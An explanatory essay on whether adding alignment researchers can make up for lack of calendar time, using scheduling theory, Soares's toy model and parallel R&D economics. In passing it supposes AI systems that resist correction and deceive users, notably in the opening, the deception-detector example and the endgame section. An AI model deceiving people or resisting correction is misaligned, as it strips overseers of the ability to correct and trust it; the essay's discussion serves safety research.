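# Can More Researchers Replace Time in AI Alignment Research?

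## What is the difference between researcher-years and calendar time?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. No method is yet known to work for systems that capable. But developers keep building more capable systems, and alignment researchers commonly fear that AI able to outmatch its developers will arrive before the problem is solved. Such a system might resist correction, so researchers may not get a second attempt. Alignment research therefore has a deadline, unlike most sciences, though nobody knows when it is.

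A field facing a deadline will naturally want to hire, but whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of years depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that alignment research lacks time more than anything else. Others reply that having many people try many ideas at once has sped up research before. Following the dispute requires distinguishing three quantities.

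A researcher-year is one person's research work for one year. It measures only effort, so ten people working for two years and two people working for ten years both put in 20 researcher-years. Calendar time is the number of years that pass from start to finish, however many people are working. Serial depth is the calendar time taken by the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

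Suppose a research programme consists of 100 experiments, each of which takes one person a year, and no experiment uses the results of another. A hundred people can finish it in a year. If instead nobody can design an experiment until the results of the previous one are known, the programme takes a century, whether it employs one researcher or a thousand. Both programmes require 100 researcher-years. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast with Sudoku puzzles in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy pile, because a solver can fill many of its blanks independently, while each blank in the hard puzzle depends on the others.

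### A task graph and its longest chain

Most projects lie somewhere between the two programmes. One example would be a project to build a detector for AI systems that deceive their users. Someone must first spend a year settling what counts as deception. Once that is settled, one person can spend two years building test systems that deceive on purpose, while another spends three years designing the detector. Collecting records of ordinary, honest behaviour takes a year and can start on the first day. The trial of the detector takes a year and can start only when the test systems, the records and the detector are ready. Repairs take a final year and depend on the results of the trial.

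A task graph shows each task as a box, with an arrow from it to every task that must wait for it. The tasks here add up to nine researcher-years. The serial depth is the total time along the longest path of arrows from beginning to end. The path through the honest records takes three years (records, trial, repairs), and the path through the test systems takes five. The path through the detector takes six (one for the definition, three for the design, one for the trial and one for repairs), so the serial depth is six years. Princeton's *Parallel Schedules*, a set of course notes, calls the longest path the "critical path".

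One person working alone needs nine years for the project. Two people need six, and a third saves no more time. Building the test systems faster doesn't help either, because they are not on the longest chain. Designing the detector faster helps, but only up to a point. Cutting its design from three years to one would shorten the project by only one year, because the five-year chain through the test systems would then be the longest.

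### How long p people need

Computer scientists worked out the general arithmetic for machines with several processors. *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) describes a model in which identical workers share a fixed list of tasks. Each task takes a known time, some tasks must wait for others, and a worker who starts a task finishes it without interruption. Let W be the total work, S the serial depth and p the number of workers.

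In a year, p people do at most p researcher-years of work, so the job takes at least W/p years. It also takes at least S years, because adding people doesn't shorten the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. The calendar time is therefore at least the larger of W/p and S.

There is also an upper limit. If nobody sits idle while a task is ready to start, the job takes at most W/p + S. Chen (2025), in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, a lecture at MIT, proves this by cutting the work into one-year pieces. Everyone can be busy in at most W/p of the years, because by then all the work is done. In every other year somebody is idle, so every piece that is ready to start must already be under way. That includes the first piece of the longest remaining chain, so the chain gets a year shorter, which can happen at most S times.

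Take a project of 100 researcher-years with a serial depth of ten years.

| People | W/p | Least possible time | Most time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 50 | 2 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| 500 | 0.2 years | 10 years | 10.2 years |

Going from five people to 50 saves between eight and 20 years, but going from 50 to 500 saves at most two more. Those two years are expensive, because 500 people employed for ten years are paid 5,000 years of salary for 100 researcher-years of work.

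The ratio W/S, here ten, is the greatest possible speedup over one person working alone. It is also the average number of people the project can keep busy if it finishes in the least possible time. Chen gives the example of a graph with 18 units of work and a longest chain of nine, which can run at most twice as fast as on one processor, however many are added. He advises programmers to have a ratio about ten times the number of processors if they want speed to rise almost in proportion to that number. By that standard, a project with a team of five would need a W/S of about 50.

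The order in which people do the tasks also matters. In one of Graham's examples, three processors take either three or five units of time to finish the same seven tasks, depending only on the order of the list. Graham also proved that adding processors can make a job take longer. An extra worker may start a minor task early, so that nobody is free when a crucial one becomes ready. Going from ten workers to 20 can lengthen the job by at most 45%, and some better ordering always avoids the delay, though someone has to find that ordering.

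### Amdahl's law

The best-known statement about the limits of parallel work comes from Amdahl (1967), who observed that "data management housekeeping" had for about ten years made up some 40% of the instructions that computers carried out in production. He thought that this housekeeping had to run in sequence, and that a specialised machine might halve its share of the instructions but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. The housekeeping alone would therefore limit any machine with many processors to between five and seven times the speed of sequential processing.

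Later writers turned the argument into a formula. If a share s of the work must run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among p workers, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p).

As p grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. When 90% of a job can run in parallel, ten workers do it about 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 workers 9.2 times and 1,000 workers 9.9 times, but the speedup never reaches ten however many workers are added. This limit drops quickly as the sequential share rises. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that is 80% parallel, which runs 2.5 times as fast on four processors and can never run more than five times as fast.

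Amdahl's law is closely related to the task graph. MIT's *Homework 5* has students prove a slightly tighter upper limit on the time, (W − S)/p + S, and dividing W by this limit gives Amdahl's formula with s equal to S/W. For five people on the project in the table, the limit is 28 years. In the formula, everyone else waits while one person works through the chain, so this is near the slow end of the range. In a real task graph, the others can often work on other tasks in the meantime, and the five might finish in as little as 20 years. The maximum speedup is ten times in both cases.

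A well-known objection comes from Gustafson (1988). *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories, for three physical simulations with sequential shares of 0.4 to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives roughly 110 to 200 for shares of that size. Gustafson explained that people with a bigger machine almost always run a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, which mainly adds parallel work. He therefore held the running time fixed and asked how much more work the machine could do in that time.

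Some research is like this. Ten times as many people can test ten times as many AI systems in the same year, which makes the findings more thorough. But someone with a deadline needs the answer sooner. Gustafson's machine did far more work in a given time, but the sequential part of each run took as long as before. If alignment needs a particular answer that takes ten one-year steps in sequence, Gustafson's result doesn't shorten the ten-year wait.

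### Problems that seem to resist parallel work

Computer scientists widely believe that some long chains of steps can't be broken up by any method, however clever. Liu and colleagues count a problem as parallel if a circuit can solve it with a number of successive layers that grows very slowly as the problem gets larger (no faster than a power of its logarithm), while the width of each layer grows no faster than a polynomial. They call problems outside this class "inherently serial". They assume, but do not prove, that some problems with manageable total work fall outside it.

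A simple example is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes step by step according to eight fixed rules about each cell and its neighbours. Under one such set of rules, Rule 110, nobody knows a general shortcut to the thousandth row, so one has to work out the 999 rows before it. The alternative is to guess all the intermediate results, check every guess at the same time, and keep the one that fits, but the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ten steps with four possible results each already require more than a million guesses.

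Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck on mathematics questions. Language models did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote over many short attempts, for the same total amount of generated text. Competition problems are closer to research than a row of cells is, but they still differ from it considerably because they have known answers and take minutes.

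The theory has acknowledged limits. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and most cases in practice may be easier to divide. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and a parallel method may reach one quickly. Nobody has shown that alignment is an inherently serial problem, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the theory applies to precisely stated questions and much of alignment work is finding out what the questions are.

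### Where the analogy with computers is weak

The same difficulty affects the task graph. A programmer can write the graph down before the program runs, but researchers discover the steps by taking them. A failed trial may send them back to the definition, and an unexpected idea may make five planned steps unnecessary, so S can only be estimated until the work is finished.

For a program, W and S can be estimated by timing it on different numbers of processors. The MIT homework describes a program that takes 100 seconds on four processors and ten seconds on 64. Given the limits above, its total work must be between 370 and 400 seconds and its longest chain between about four and ten seconds. The same experiment is impossible for alignment, because nobody can solve the problem once with four people and then again with 64.

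Task durations are also uncertain. *Scheduling Anomalies*, a set of lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, notes that the standard theory takes task times as known, "which they often aren't". A plan based on average durations will tend to underestimate the time needed to reach an answer, because a step that needs several results must wait for the slowest one. Suppose two tasks each take either one year or three, with equal odds. Each takes two years on average, but a step that needs both must wait an average of two and a half years. The more results a step needs, the longer the expected wait.

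The processors in Graham's model are identical, so it makes no difference which of them takes the next task on the longest chain. Researchers differ greatly, and one may need five years for a step that a second could finish in six months and a third might never manage. Serial depth therefore depends partly on who is doing the work, and adding researchers could shorten the chain itself if one of them were much faster at the crucial step and worked on it. A larger field also has a drawback, because people, unlike the processors in the model, must spend part of their time on coordination.

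## Why do some researchers think alignment is limited by calendar time?

Nate Soares made the best-known case for calendar time as the limit in a short 2022 post, *A note about differential technological development*. The title refers to the idea that people should develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Soares was answering AI researchers who said their work made AI more capable but helped alignment even more, and so did good on balance. He thought most such work did more harm than good, because it left less time to solve alignment while mostly advancing the kind of alignment research that many people can do at once.

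Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument nine years earlier in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), which used "friendly AI", or FAI, for what researchers now call aligned AI. He thought people would most likely fail to build it because of the "total serial research depth" of the theory it needed, which would have to explain how an AI can keep improving itself without losing its goals. He thought unfriendly AI needed less insight, because its builders could combine many separate pieces and make up for poor understanding with computing power. He therefore expected a richer world to speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI, and half-seriously wished for slower economic growth, so that the deadline might fall in 2055 instead of 2035. One commenter replied that this argument relied on a long list of claims and gave them less than a 1% chance of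 all being true. Yudkowsky answered that a long enough list of supposedly necessary steps would have made even the moon landing look impossible.

### The toy model

Soares imagines that it takes 1,000 researcher-years to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Of these, 900 can be divided into pieces that take one person five years each and can all be done at the same time. That makes 180 pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares considers it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The field would then need 18,000 researcher-years of work to get 900 useful ones.

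The remaining 100 researcher-years form four pieces, each a series of steps that takes 25 years however many people help. Some readers were confused because Soares doesn't say outright whether the four pieces follow one another. If they did, the job would take 100 years, and the next part of his argument, which supposes that AGI is 26 years away, would make no sense. The pieces must therefore run in parallel, with four people starting on the first day and finishing together 25 years later.

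The total work is 1,000 researcher-years and the serial depth is 25 years, so the project can use 40 people on average. Forty people can finish in 25 years if four take the long pieces and the other 36 do five short pieces each. Twenty people would need 50 years. With 184 people, the short pieces take only five years, but the long pieces still take 25, so 180 people have nothing to do for the last 20 years.

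If AGI is 26 years away, the field has a year to spare. Now suppose that some piece of research immediately completes all 900 researcher-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer. That research does nine-tenths of the job, but Soares calls the loss of the two years "a death sentence". The field now has 24 years, and each of the four long pieces will be a year short of completion when AGI arrives. Researchers will have done 996 of the 1,000 researcher-years without solving the problem. Without that piece of research, 40 people would have solved it in time.

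### What the model assumes

The arithmetic is correct and follows from the lower limit in Graham's model. Everything else in the toy model is an assumption, including the 25 years, and Soares says his real picture of the research is more complicated.

He also chose the deadline to make the point. Losing two years is decisive only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. With 40 years left, the field would still have enough time, and with 20 it would fail anyway. Since both the deadline and the serial depth are unknown, the harm from losing two years is the chance that they prove decisive. Suppose the time available could be anything from 20 years too short to 20 years too long, with every value equally likely. Losing two years then lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%. That is a large loss, but a field that was also badly short of people might gain more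 than that from 900 researcher-years of finished work. One commenter asked Soares for numbers for a similar reason, saying that almost everything people do slightly affects the date of AGI and that other effects, such as those on AI developers' attitudes, are often larger.

Another commenter pointed out that building AGI has serial and parallel parts too. Research that helps with both alignment and AGI may not bring AGI any closer if it advances only the parallel part of building AGI. The commenter guessed that Soares would expect few serial steps to remain before AGI, in which case nearly any progress would shorten the wait. Yudkowsky's 2013 post takes that view. In the discussion below it, he judged the odds to be between two to one and four to one that work on friendly AI is harder to divide among many people than work on AGI.

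The most doubtful assumption is that the long pieces will always take 25 years. Katja Grace questioned this in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky. She argued that if the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher can then take a problem through more steps before a successor has to learn it from the beginning, so growth should favour serial work. She admits that this fails if growth speeds up everything except people's ability to think.

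Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, treats the limit as one that better tools can raise. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. But an accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and he thinks that in the past they have usually improved fast enough that shortages of people and money limited progress more than time did. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had made a similar point about peer review, which lets mathematicians divide naturally serial work by building on one another's results.

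A problem that takes 25 years with today's tools may therefore take less time with the tools of ten years from now, and the toy model leaves this out. Trammell still thinks there is a limit to how many researchers can be useful at any given moment. In AI research, extra computing power allows more experiments at the same time, but each experiment takes just as long unless the chips get faster. He says that researchers have "barely" studied how quickly the limit rises. His examples come from engineering and computing, so they offer little evidence about how fast people can come up with new concepts.

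### Which alignment work is serial?

Soares suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people can do more alignment work in parallel the closer it is to observing how existing AI systems behave, and that the work becomes more serial the more it depends on having a good theory or the right concepts. His clearest parallel example is a kind of psychology for AI. If developers could build comprehensible AI systems and researchers had good tools for looking inside them, many people could study how one of these systems thinks, though he doubted that this would happen in practice. His clearest serial example is working out what minds and optimisation are, in enough detail to aim an AGI reliably at a chosen goal. Much of the alignment research of 2022 seemed to him to lie in between.

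A hundred people can run a hundred tests of a chatbot, but Soares gives two reasons why new concepts may take years or decades. First, someone may have to withdraw for years to rebuild a subject's ideas, as he thinks general relativity and Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry required. Second, he thinks fields often advance by generations. A field grows up around concepts that are subtly wrong. Its students learn enough of the technical machinery to understand the problem while still young enough to find a new way of looking at it, and they replace the old concepts with better ones. The cycle may then repeat. Soares sees this pattern in mathematical analysis and quantum physics, among other fields, and quotes Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die. If alignment needs three such cycles, the field can hardly fit them into five years, whatever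 its size, and even 25 years seemed fast to him. This is his own reading of history, and he doesn't look for fields that developed differently.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, adds that even after someone finds the right concepts, it takes time to refine the arguments, gather the evidence and write the teaching materials needed for others to accept them. He cites the gradual acceptance of evolution and plate tectonics. He also says that Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins, two prominent figures in AI, have rejected basic safety arguments for years although they know the counterarguments. This example is less convincing, because a long disagreement doesn't show which side is slow to learn, and Hawkins has written at length about why he finds the arguments unpersuasive.

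Byrnes's other examples are more practical. If safety depends on complicated tools, people need time to design, build, test and debug them. An organisation that grows very fast must hire people who know less or need long training. These delays would affect even work that could in principle be done in parallel, but the field can reduce them by training people and building tools early.

### Research that also speeds up AI

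Soares's conclusion about capabilities research follows if the rule of thumb and the toy model are both right. He thinks that when researchers justify one unit of capabilities progress by pointing to two units of alignment progress, the alignment progress is usually on work that can be done in parallel, while the capabilities progress shortens the calendar time left. He illustrates this with an imaginary researcher who wants to advance capabilities until AGI is close and then pause. The researcher admits that few years will remain by then, but expects many more researcher-years because the obvious danger will attract money and the best minds. Soares doubts that the world would react so sensibly, but his main answer is that even if it did, the new researchers couldn't complete a long series of steps in the few years left.

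He made a partial exception for agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals, reasoning and optimisation in idealised agents, in which his institute long specialised. A breakthrough there might also speed up AI, but he thought the field's alignment progress was much more serial than most alignment progress, and he expected its researchers to be more careful about publishing dangerous results. He still didn't want everyone to switch to it, because he thought it was unlikely to succeed.

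A footnote to this exception weakens Soares's case against mainstream work. He says that unusual research, if it affects the date of AGI at all, is more likely to bring it much closer, whereas someone else would probably have had a mainstream idea a few months or years later. If so, when a researcher publishes a mainstream result, the field loses at most that much time, and often much less, because AGI usually depends on other missing results too. Most of the harm would come from many researchers reasoning in the same way. Soares argues that small individual delays still add up, and that nobody needs to wait for others to join in.

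### Can engineering do without a theory?

One commenter noticed that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, and called such work almost uniquely serial among human activities. Engineering is usually much easier to divide among people, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. Someone defending Soares agreed about engineering but said the choice of examples was no coincidence. Engineers can work in large numbers once they know what they are trying to build and how to measure success. But nobody yet knew how to align an AGI even in principle, so the field first had to invent the framework in which engineers could work.

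The two sides therefore agree about engineering and disagree about whether alignment needs a theory first. Another commenter thought a craft might be enough, meaning methods that work on current and near-future AI even though nobody fully understands why. People could then use the aligned AI to help develop methods for the next, more capable AI before anyone builds it. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity". The steps would still have to happen in order, but each could take much less than 25 years. The plan also requires AI to improve gradually, and the commenter expected it to take at least a few years to go from the level of a "village idiot" to that of the mathematician John von Neumann.

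Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, proposes starting with the alignment research he is most hopeful about automating, where people can check the results by experiment or formal methods. AI could then do a huge amount of this research, which would help people automate the conceptual part safely. If that succeeds, AI could take over the steps that Soares expects to need decades of human thought, and might finish them much sooner. Carlsmith thinks this plan has a real chance of success, but that failure is also plausible. A reader of Byrnes's essay worried that such plans would automate the alignment research that is easiest to automate and leave the central problems unsolved.

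Soares expects a craft to fail when it matters most. He predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new kinds of task while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Lessons from weaker systems would then be a poor guide, especially if nobody understood why the methods had worked. He adds that some mistakes with AGI would be fatal, so researchers need to identify them in advance. His defenders deny that they are asking for perfection, and quote Yudkowsky, who said he would accept any method that let a powerful AGI do a crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

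A commenter who disagreed called the sharp left turn a remnant of older theories in which AI becomes superhuman almost overnight. The value of a craft does depend largely on whether this prediction is right. Researchers can find and correct faults in their methods as they go if each generation of AI resembles the last, but they may not get the chance if one generation is suddenly very different.

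### Work that has to wait for capable systems

Some alignment work may be serial but impossible to start yet. One commenter compared the field to safety research for nuclear fusion, which is hard to separate from research on making fusion work. Another said that much conceptual work in alignment was confused because it lacked real systems to test ideas on. For example, a third commenter said that researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, can't make sense of what small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits have learned, but mostly can with larger networks trained on photographs. Researchers who had only the small networks could have worked for years without finding this out.

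Soares accepts part of this. He says the field can't do all its work before AGI and will need some trial and error with working systems. But he expects it to have at most a few years for this, and he wants researchers to reach that stage with a detailed plan that needs only moderate changes. He also didn't think in 2022 that the field was short of systems to study, since people's understanding already lagged far behind what existing AI could do.

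Byrnes calls the late work "endgame safety" and agrees that it is unavoidable. For example, nobody can check an AGI's source code before someone has written it. But he sees no reason to hurry towards the endgame. He says that bringing it forward by some number of years is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for that long. The late work gets done either way, but the field loses whatever it could have done in those years. He also expects researchers in the endgame to be under severe pressure, because a less careful competitor may be about to release an AGI. They might have a deceptive AI to study and still not know how to fix it, or they might find that the only solution is to start again with a different kind of AI.

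The task graph shows when it could make sense to build capable systems sooner. Suppose alignment needs 15 years of work that can start today, followed by five years of work on systems close to AGI. If those systems arrive in 20 years and dangerous AGI arrives three years later, the field will be two years short. Delaying both by a decade, or bringing both forward equally, wouldn't help because the last five years of work would still have to fit into three. Only a longer interval between the two would help, so anyone who wants capable systems sooner has to show that getting them sooner would lengthen that interval.

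Some people argue that AGI would improve more slowly if it came earlier, because developers would have less spare hardware to run it on. If it comes late, the world will have built up a large stock of computing hardware, and developers will be able to improve the first systems very quickly by running them on more of it. Byrnes considers this argument fragile because it depends on guessing which shortages will slow down AI at each stage. He also believes the world already has more than enough hardware, in which case hurrying gains nothing.

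A reader of his essay gave a different reason to start early, based on who owns the best AI. If three companies have systems that can automate research and one of them works mainly on safety, about a third of the automated research might go to alignment. Two years later there might be eight such companies and still only one focused on safety, so the share would fall to about an eighth. The reader acknowledged that this assumes the systems can do useful alignment research, and that people can trust them to do it before alignment is solved.

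### Can anyone tell in advance?

Soares advises protecting the serial work, which requires some idea of which work is serial. One commenter objected that this assumes an all-knowing planner who assigns researchers to problems, when in practice people may learn which problems are important only from the results of parallel research. Asked why the argument needed such a planner, the commenter conceded that it didn't strictly need one, but said that the less people know about which work is serial, the weaker the reason for favouring work that merely looks serial.

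Interpretability shows how hard it can be to sort research into serial and parallel work. Soares treats the study of an AI's thinking as parallel once good tools exist. But another commenter argued that some of the work of building those tools is serial, such as working out how to interpret the currently dominant type of AI model at all. Someone who classed the whole area as parallel might put it off until more people were available, and so delay a step that everything else depends on.

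The uncertainty affects the value of hiring more than the value of time. A manager who hires 50 people must assign them to particular tasks, which may not be on the longest chain. An extra year helps whichever tasks are on that chain, if people are working on them.

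## Does pursuing many approaches at once shorten the wait?

Researchers who can't tell which tasks are on the longest chain can still have several teams each try a different approach to the whole problem, and use whichever solution arrives first. Soares argued in a 2023 post that this saves little time. He wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, quadrupling the size of a highly skilled team would cut the time it needs to about a quarter.

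Soares had noticed that newcomers with enough vision and drive to lead research nearly always pursued their own direction. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another early leader of the field, gained nothing from each other's programmes, and John Wentworth's arrival didn't really speed up either of them. Helpers and good administration might make one leader about twice as fast. Soares had tried a few ways to get several leaders to work on the same approach, without success. He didn't think anyone was at fault. The range of possible approaches is huge, few people have an intuition that can guide them through it, and the next person who has one will probably want to try a new approach.

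Soares's toy model supposes that every leader's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. A tenth or a hundredth leader then saves no time, because the answer arrives 30 years after the first leader began. Soares added that real approaches take different amounts of time, so new leaders should bring the expected date forward at least a little. Several replies addressed this point. One commenter replaced the fixed 30 years with a random time that averages 30, and calculated that n leaders would then need only 30/n years on average, the same as if their efforts had stacked.

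### The fastest of ten

Both calculations are right, and they differ only in the assumed spread of completion times. Suppose ten teams work independently, and let F(t) be the chance that a given team finishes within t years. The chance that all ten are still working after t years is (1 − F(t))¹⁰, and the average wait for the first success is the area under that curve. In every row of this table, a single team takes 30 years on average.

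| Time one team needs | Average wait with ten teams | Success within 15 years, one team | Success within 15 years, ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 0% | 0% |
| Random, with the same chance of success at every moment | 3 years | 39% | 99% |
| 20 years, then a random time averaging 10 | 21 years | 0% | 0% |
| Six random steps averaging 5 years each, teams working apart | about 14 years | 8% | 58% |
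| The same six steps, teams sharing every result | 3 years | 8% | over 99.9% |

The commenter assumed an exponential distribution, in which a team has about a 3% chance of succeeding in any given year, no matter how long it has already worked. Ten teams have ten such chances at once, so the average wait for the first success falls to a tenth. But if no approach can succeed in its first 20 years, ten teams can shorten only the average wait after that, from ten years to one.

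In the six-step case, the time each step takes is exponentially distributed with an average of five years, and nobody can begin a step before the previous one is finished. If ten teams work without communicating, the first takes about 14 years on average to finish all six steps, because a team must be lucky at several of them to finish early. If the teams publish everything, all ten can start on the next step as soon as one of them completes the current one. Each step then takes half a year on average, and all six take three years.

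If success can come at any time, the nine extra teams raise the chance of meeting a 15-year deadline from 39% to near certainty. But if every approach needs 20 years, neither they nor a thousand more teams would help meet it.

### Order and minimum duration

Extra people shorten the wait even though the six steps must be done in order. The task graph implies that they wouldn't, because it gives each step a fixed length. When a step's length depends on luck, more people reach a successful attempt sooner, and ten teams can finish a strictly ordered series in a tenth of the time.

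A minimum duration for each step limits how much parallel work can shorten the wait. Suppose each of the six steps takes three years plus a random time averaging two years. A single team still needs 30 years on average. Ten teams that share everything need an average of 19.2 years, and no number of teams can finish in less than 18. One commenter who favoured many bets said that Soares's point would still hold if each bet needed some minimum time to produce results. Another compared researchers to search programs that must run for a while before they produce anything useful.

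Computer scientists have tested this arithmetic on programs that search at random and stop when they find a correct answer. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, considered many copies of such a program running at once until the fastest one finishes. If a run needs a minimum time x₀ and then an exponential time averaging 1/λ, n copies are faster than one by a factor of

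(x₀ + 1/λ) / (x₀ + 1/(nλ)).

With no minimum, this speedup equals n. With a minimum x₀ above zero, it can't exceed 1 + 1/(x₀λ), which is 1.5 for a 20-year minimum followed by a further wait that depends on chance and averages ten years. Truchet and colleagues timed single runs on three classical puzzles and used the times to predict the speedup from running many copies. The predictions were close to the real speedups for up to 100 processors, but were off by about 20% at 256 processors.

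### What shape do research times have?

The nearest substitute for such timings in research is a list of mathematical conjectures with the dates when people posed and settled them. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them settled. The times to proof fitted an exponential distribution with an average of 100 years reasonably well. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used a similar list updated in 2020 and also found a roughly exponential pattern, with half the conjectures settled within 117 years.

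This is only weak support for the commenter. Hisano and Sornette found that three other kinds of distribution fitted about as well, and they suspected that their list left out many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades, so it could hardly reveal a minimum of five or ten years. The list also mixes easy problems with hard ones. It might look much the same if each conjecture needed a fixed time and those times differed widely, in which case extra mathematicians would not have helped with any of them. Most famous conjectures also attracted many people, so the dates record the fastest of many attempts rather than a typical one.

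A pure exponential is also doubtful for alignment because it implies that 100 independent teams would solve a 30-year problem in less than four months on average, which is barely enough time to train a new researcher. There must be some minimum, but its length is disputed. One reader of Soares's post, who also thought that fields advance by generations, said new fields usually need 30 to 40 years to mature. He knew of none that had gone faster, but he presented no data. Pursuing many approaches at once could save decades if the minimum is two or three years, but very little if it is 20.

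### Approaches that may never work

Soares's toy model optimistically assumes that every approach eventually succeeds. Another commenter thought it more realistic to assume that most current directions lead almost nowhere, and that nobody can tell which ones until someone tries them. In that case, the average wait is no longer a useful measure because success may never come, but more teams can still improve the chance that at least one approach works.

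Ten approaches that each have an independent 10% chance of working give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In an online discussion titled *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, one participant suggested creating a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, in the hope that perhaps 1% would succeed. If each team has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success is 63% with a hundred teams and nearly 100% with a thousand. Someone replied that this was a good idea but didn't really divide the theoretical work, because many people would each be doing all of it in the hope that one would succeed.

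The benefit of trying many approaches depends heavily on whether they are independent. Suppose all ten approaches rely on the same assumption, such as that the first dangerous AI will resemble today's language models, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being true. Each approach has a 20% chance of working if the assumption is true and none if it's false, so each still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is now 45% instead of 65%. Using a hundred such approaches raises it to just under 50%, and adding more can never raise it above that. A hundred independent approaches with the same individual odds would almost certainly include a success.

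### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Economists worked on the same question during the Cold War, when the US Air Force had to choose between competing designs for new weapons. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a memorandum for the research institute RAND, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. He published a fuller version in 1961, and Scherer (2011) goes through its main example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

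The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and test, and has a 40% chance of turning out to be a good design rather than a poor one. Developing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, and developing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once, but it develops only one further, and picks a good one if it has one.

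| Prototypes at once | Average time | Average cost | Cost if each month of delay is worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 months | $90.0 million | $148.0 million |
| 2 | 50.8 months | $88.0 million | $138.8 million |
| 3 | 46.5 months | $90.8 million | $137.3 million |
| 5 | 42.3 months | $103.9 million | $146.2 million |

Two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one. The second costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having to develop a poor design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. Each prototype after that still shortens the expected wait, but costs more than it saves. If a month is worth $1 million, three prototypes are best. No number of prototypes could deliver the fighter in less than 40 months, because building one takes 20 months and finishing a good one takes 20 more.

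Scherer objects that Nelson left out an obvious alternative: trying one prototype at a time and abandoning it if it is poor. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any parallel plan, but takes 65.7 months, so it suits an organisation that can wait. He also finds that learning from failures favours running projects in turn, while learning between simultaneous projects favours running them together. The more valuable success is, the more projects should run at once. By this reasoning, a field that fears a catastrophe by a certain date should run a great many at once, as the builders of the atomic bomb did with their methods for producing its fuel.

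Alignment fits two of Nelson's three conditions well, because it needs a large advance and nobody knows which approach is best. It is less clear that alignment has anything like his prototype test, from which the Air Force learns for certain after 20 months which designs are good. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, tests on today's systems can't show which alignment methods are good, and the field might continue with the wrong one or fail to recognise the right one. The table of ten teams has the same weakness, since it assumes that everyone will recognise a solution when it arrives.

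### Spreading out or concentrating

More approaches mean fewer people on each. Soares estimates that helpers make a leader about twice as fast. For a rough comparison, suppose 20 people could either each follow their own approach or form four teams of five, with each team working twice as fast as a person alone.

If one person needs an exponential time averaging 30 years, the first of 20 separate attempts succeeds after 1.5 years on average and the first of four teams after 3.75, so spreading out is better. If one person needs 20 years plus a random time averaging ten, and helpers speed up both parts, the averages are 20.5 years for 20 separate attempts and just over 11 for four teams. With a limit of 15 years, the separate attempts have no chance of success and the four teams have a 98% chance. The more predictable the work, the stronger the case for concentrating people in fewer teams.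 When the work is predictable, adding a few close collaborators to each leader's team may help more than adding many new leaders, even if the collaborators never more than double the leader's speed.

This assumes that all 20 people could lead if they wanted to, which Soares doubts. One commenter disagreed, saying that most of the people they had talked to had their own research intuitions but believed they had to fit somebody else's idea of alignment research to get paid. Another blamed the culture of the online forums where much of the field discusses its work, saying that academic journals make authors build on earlier results, while the forums reward people for inventing their own versions.

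Evidence from contests also suggests that the best number of attempts depends on how uncertain the problem is. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined 9,661 software contests. Extra competitors made everyone try less hard, but they also made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptionally good solution. The second effect was larger on more uncertain problems, so adding competitors improved the results there, while the loss of effort was larger on less uncertain ones. Alignment is surely one of the more uncertain problems, but its researchers are not competing for a prize, and research programmes last much longer than software contests.

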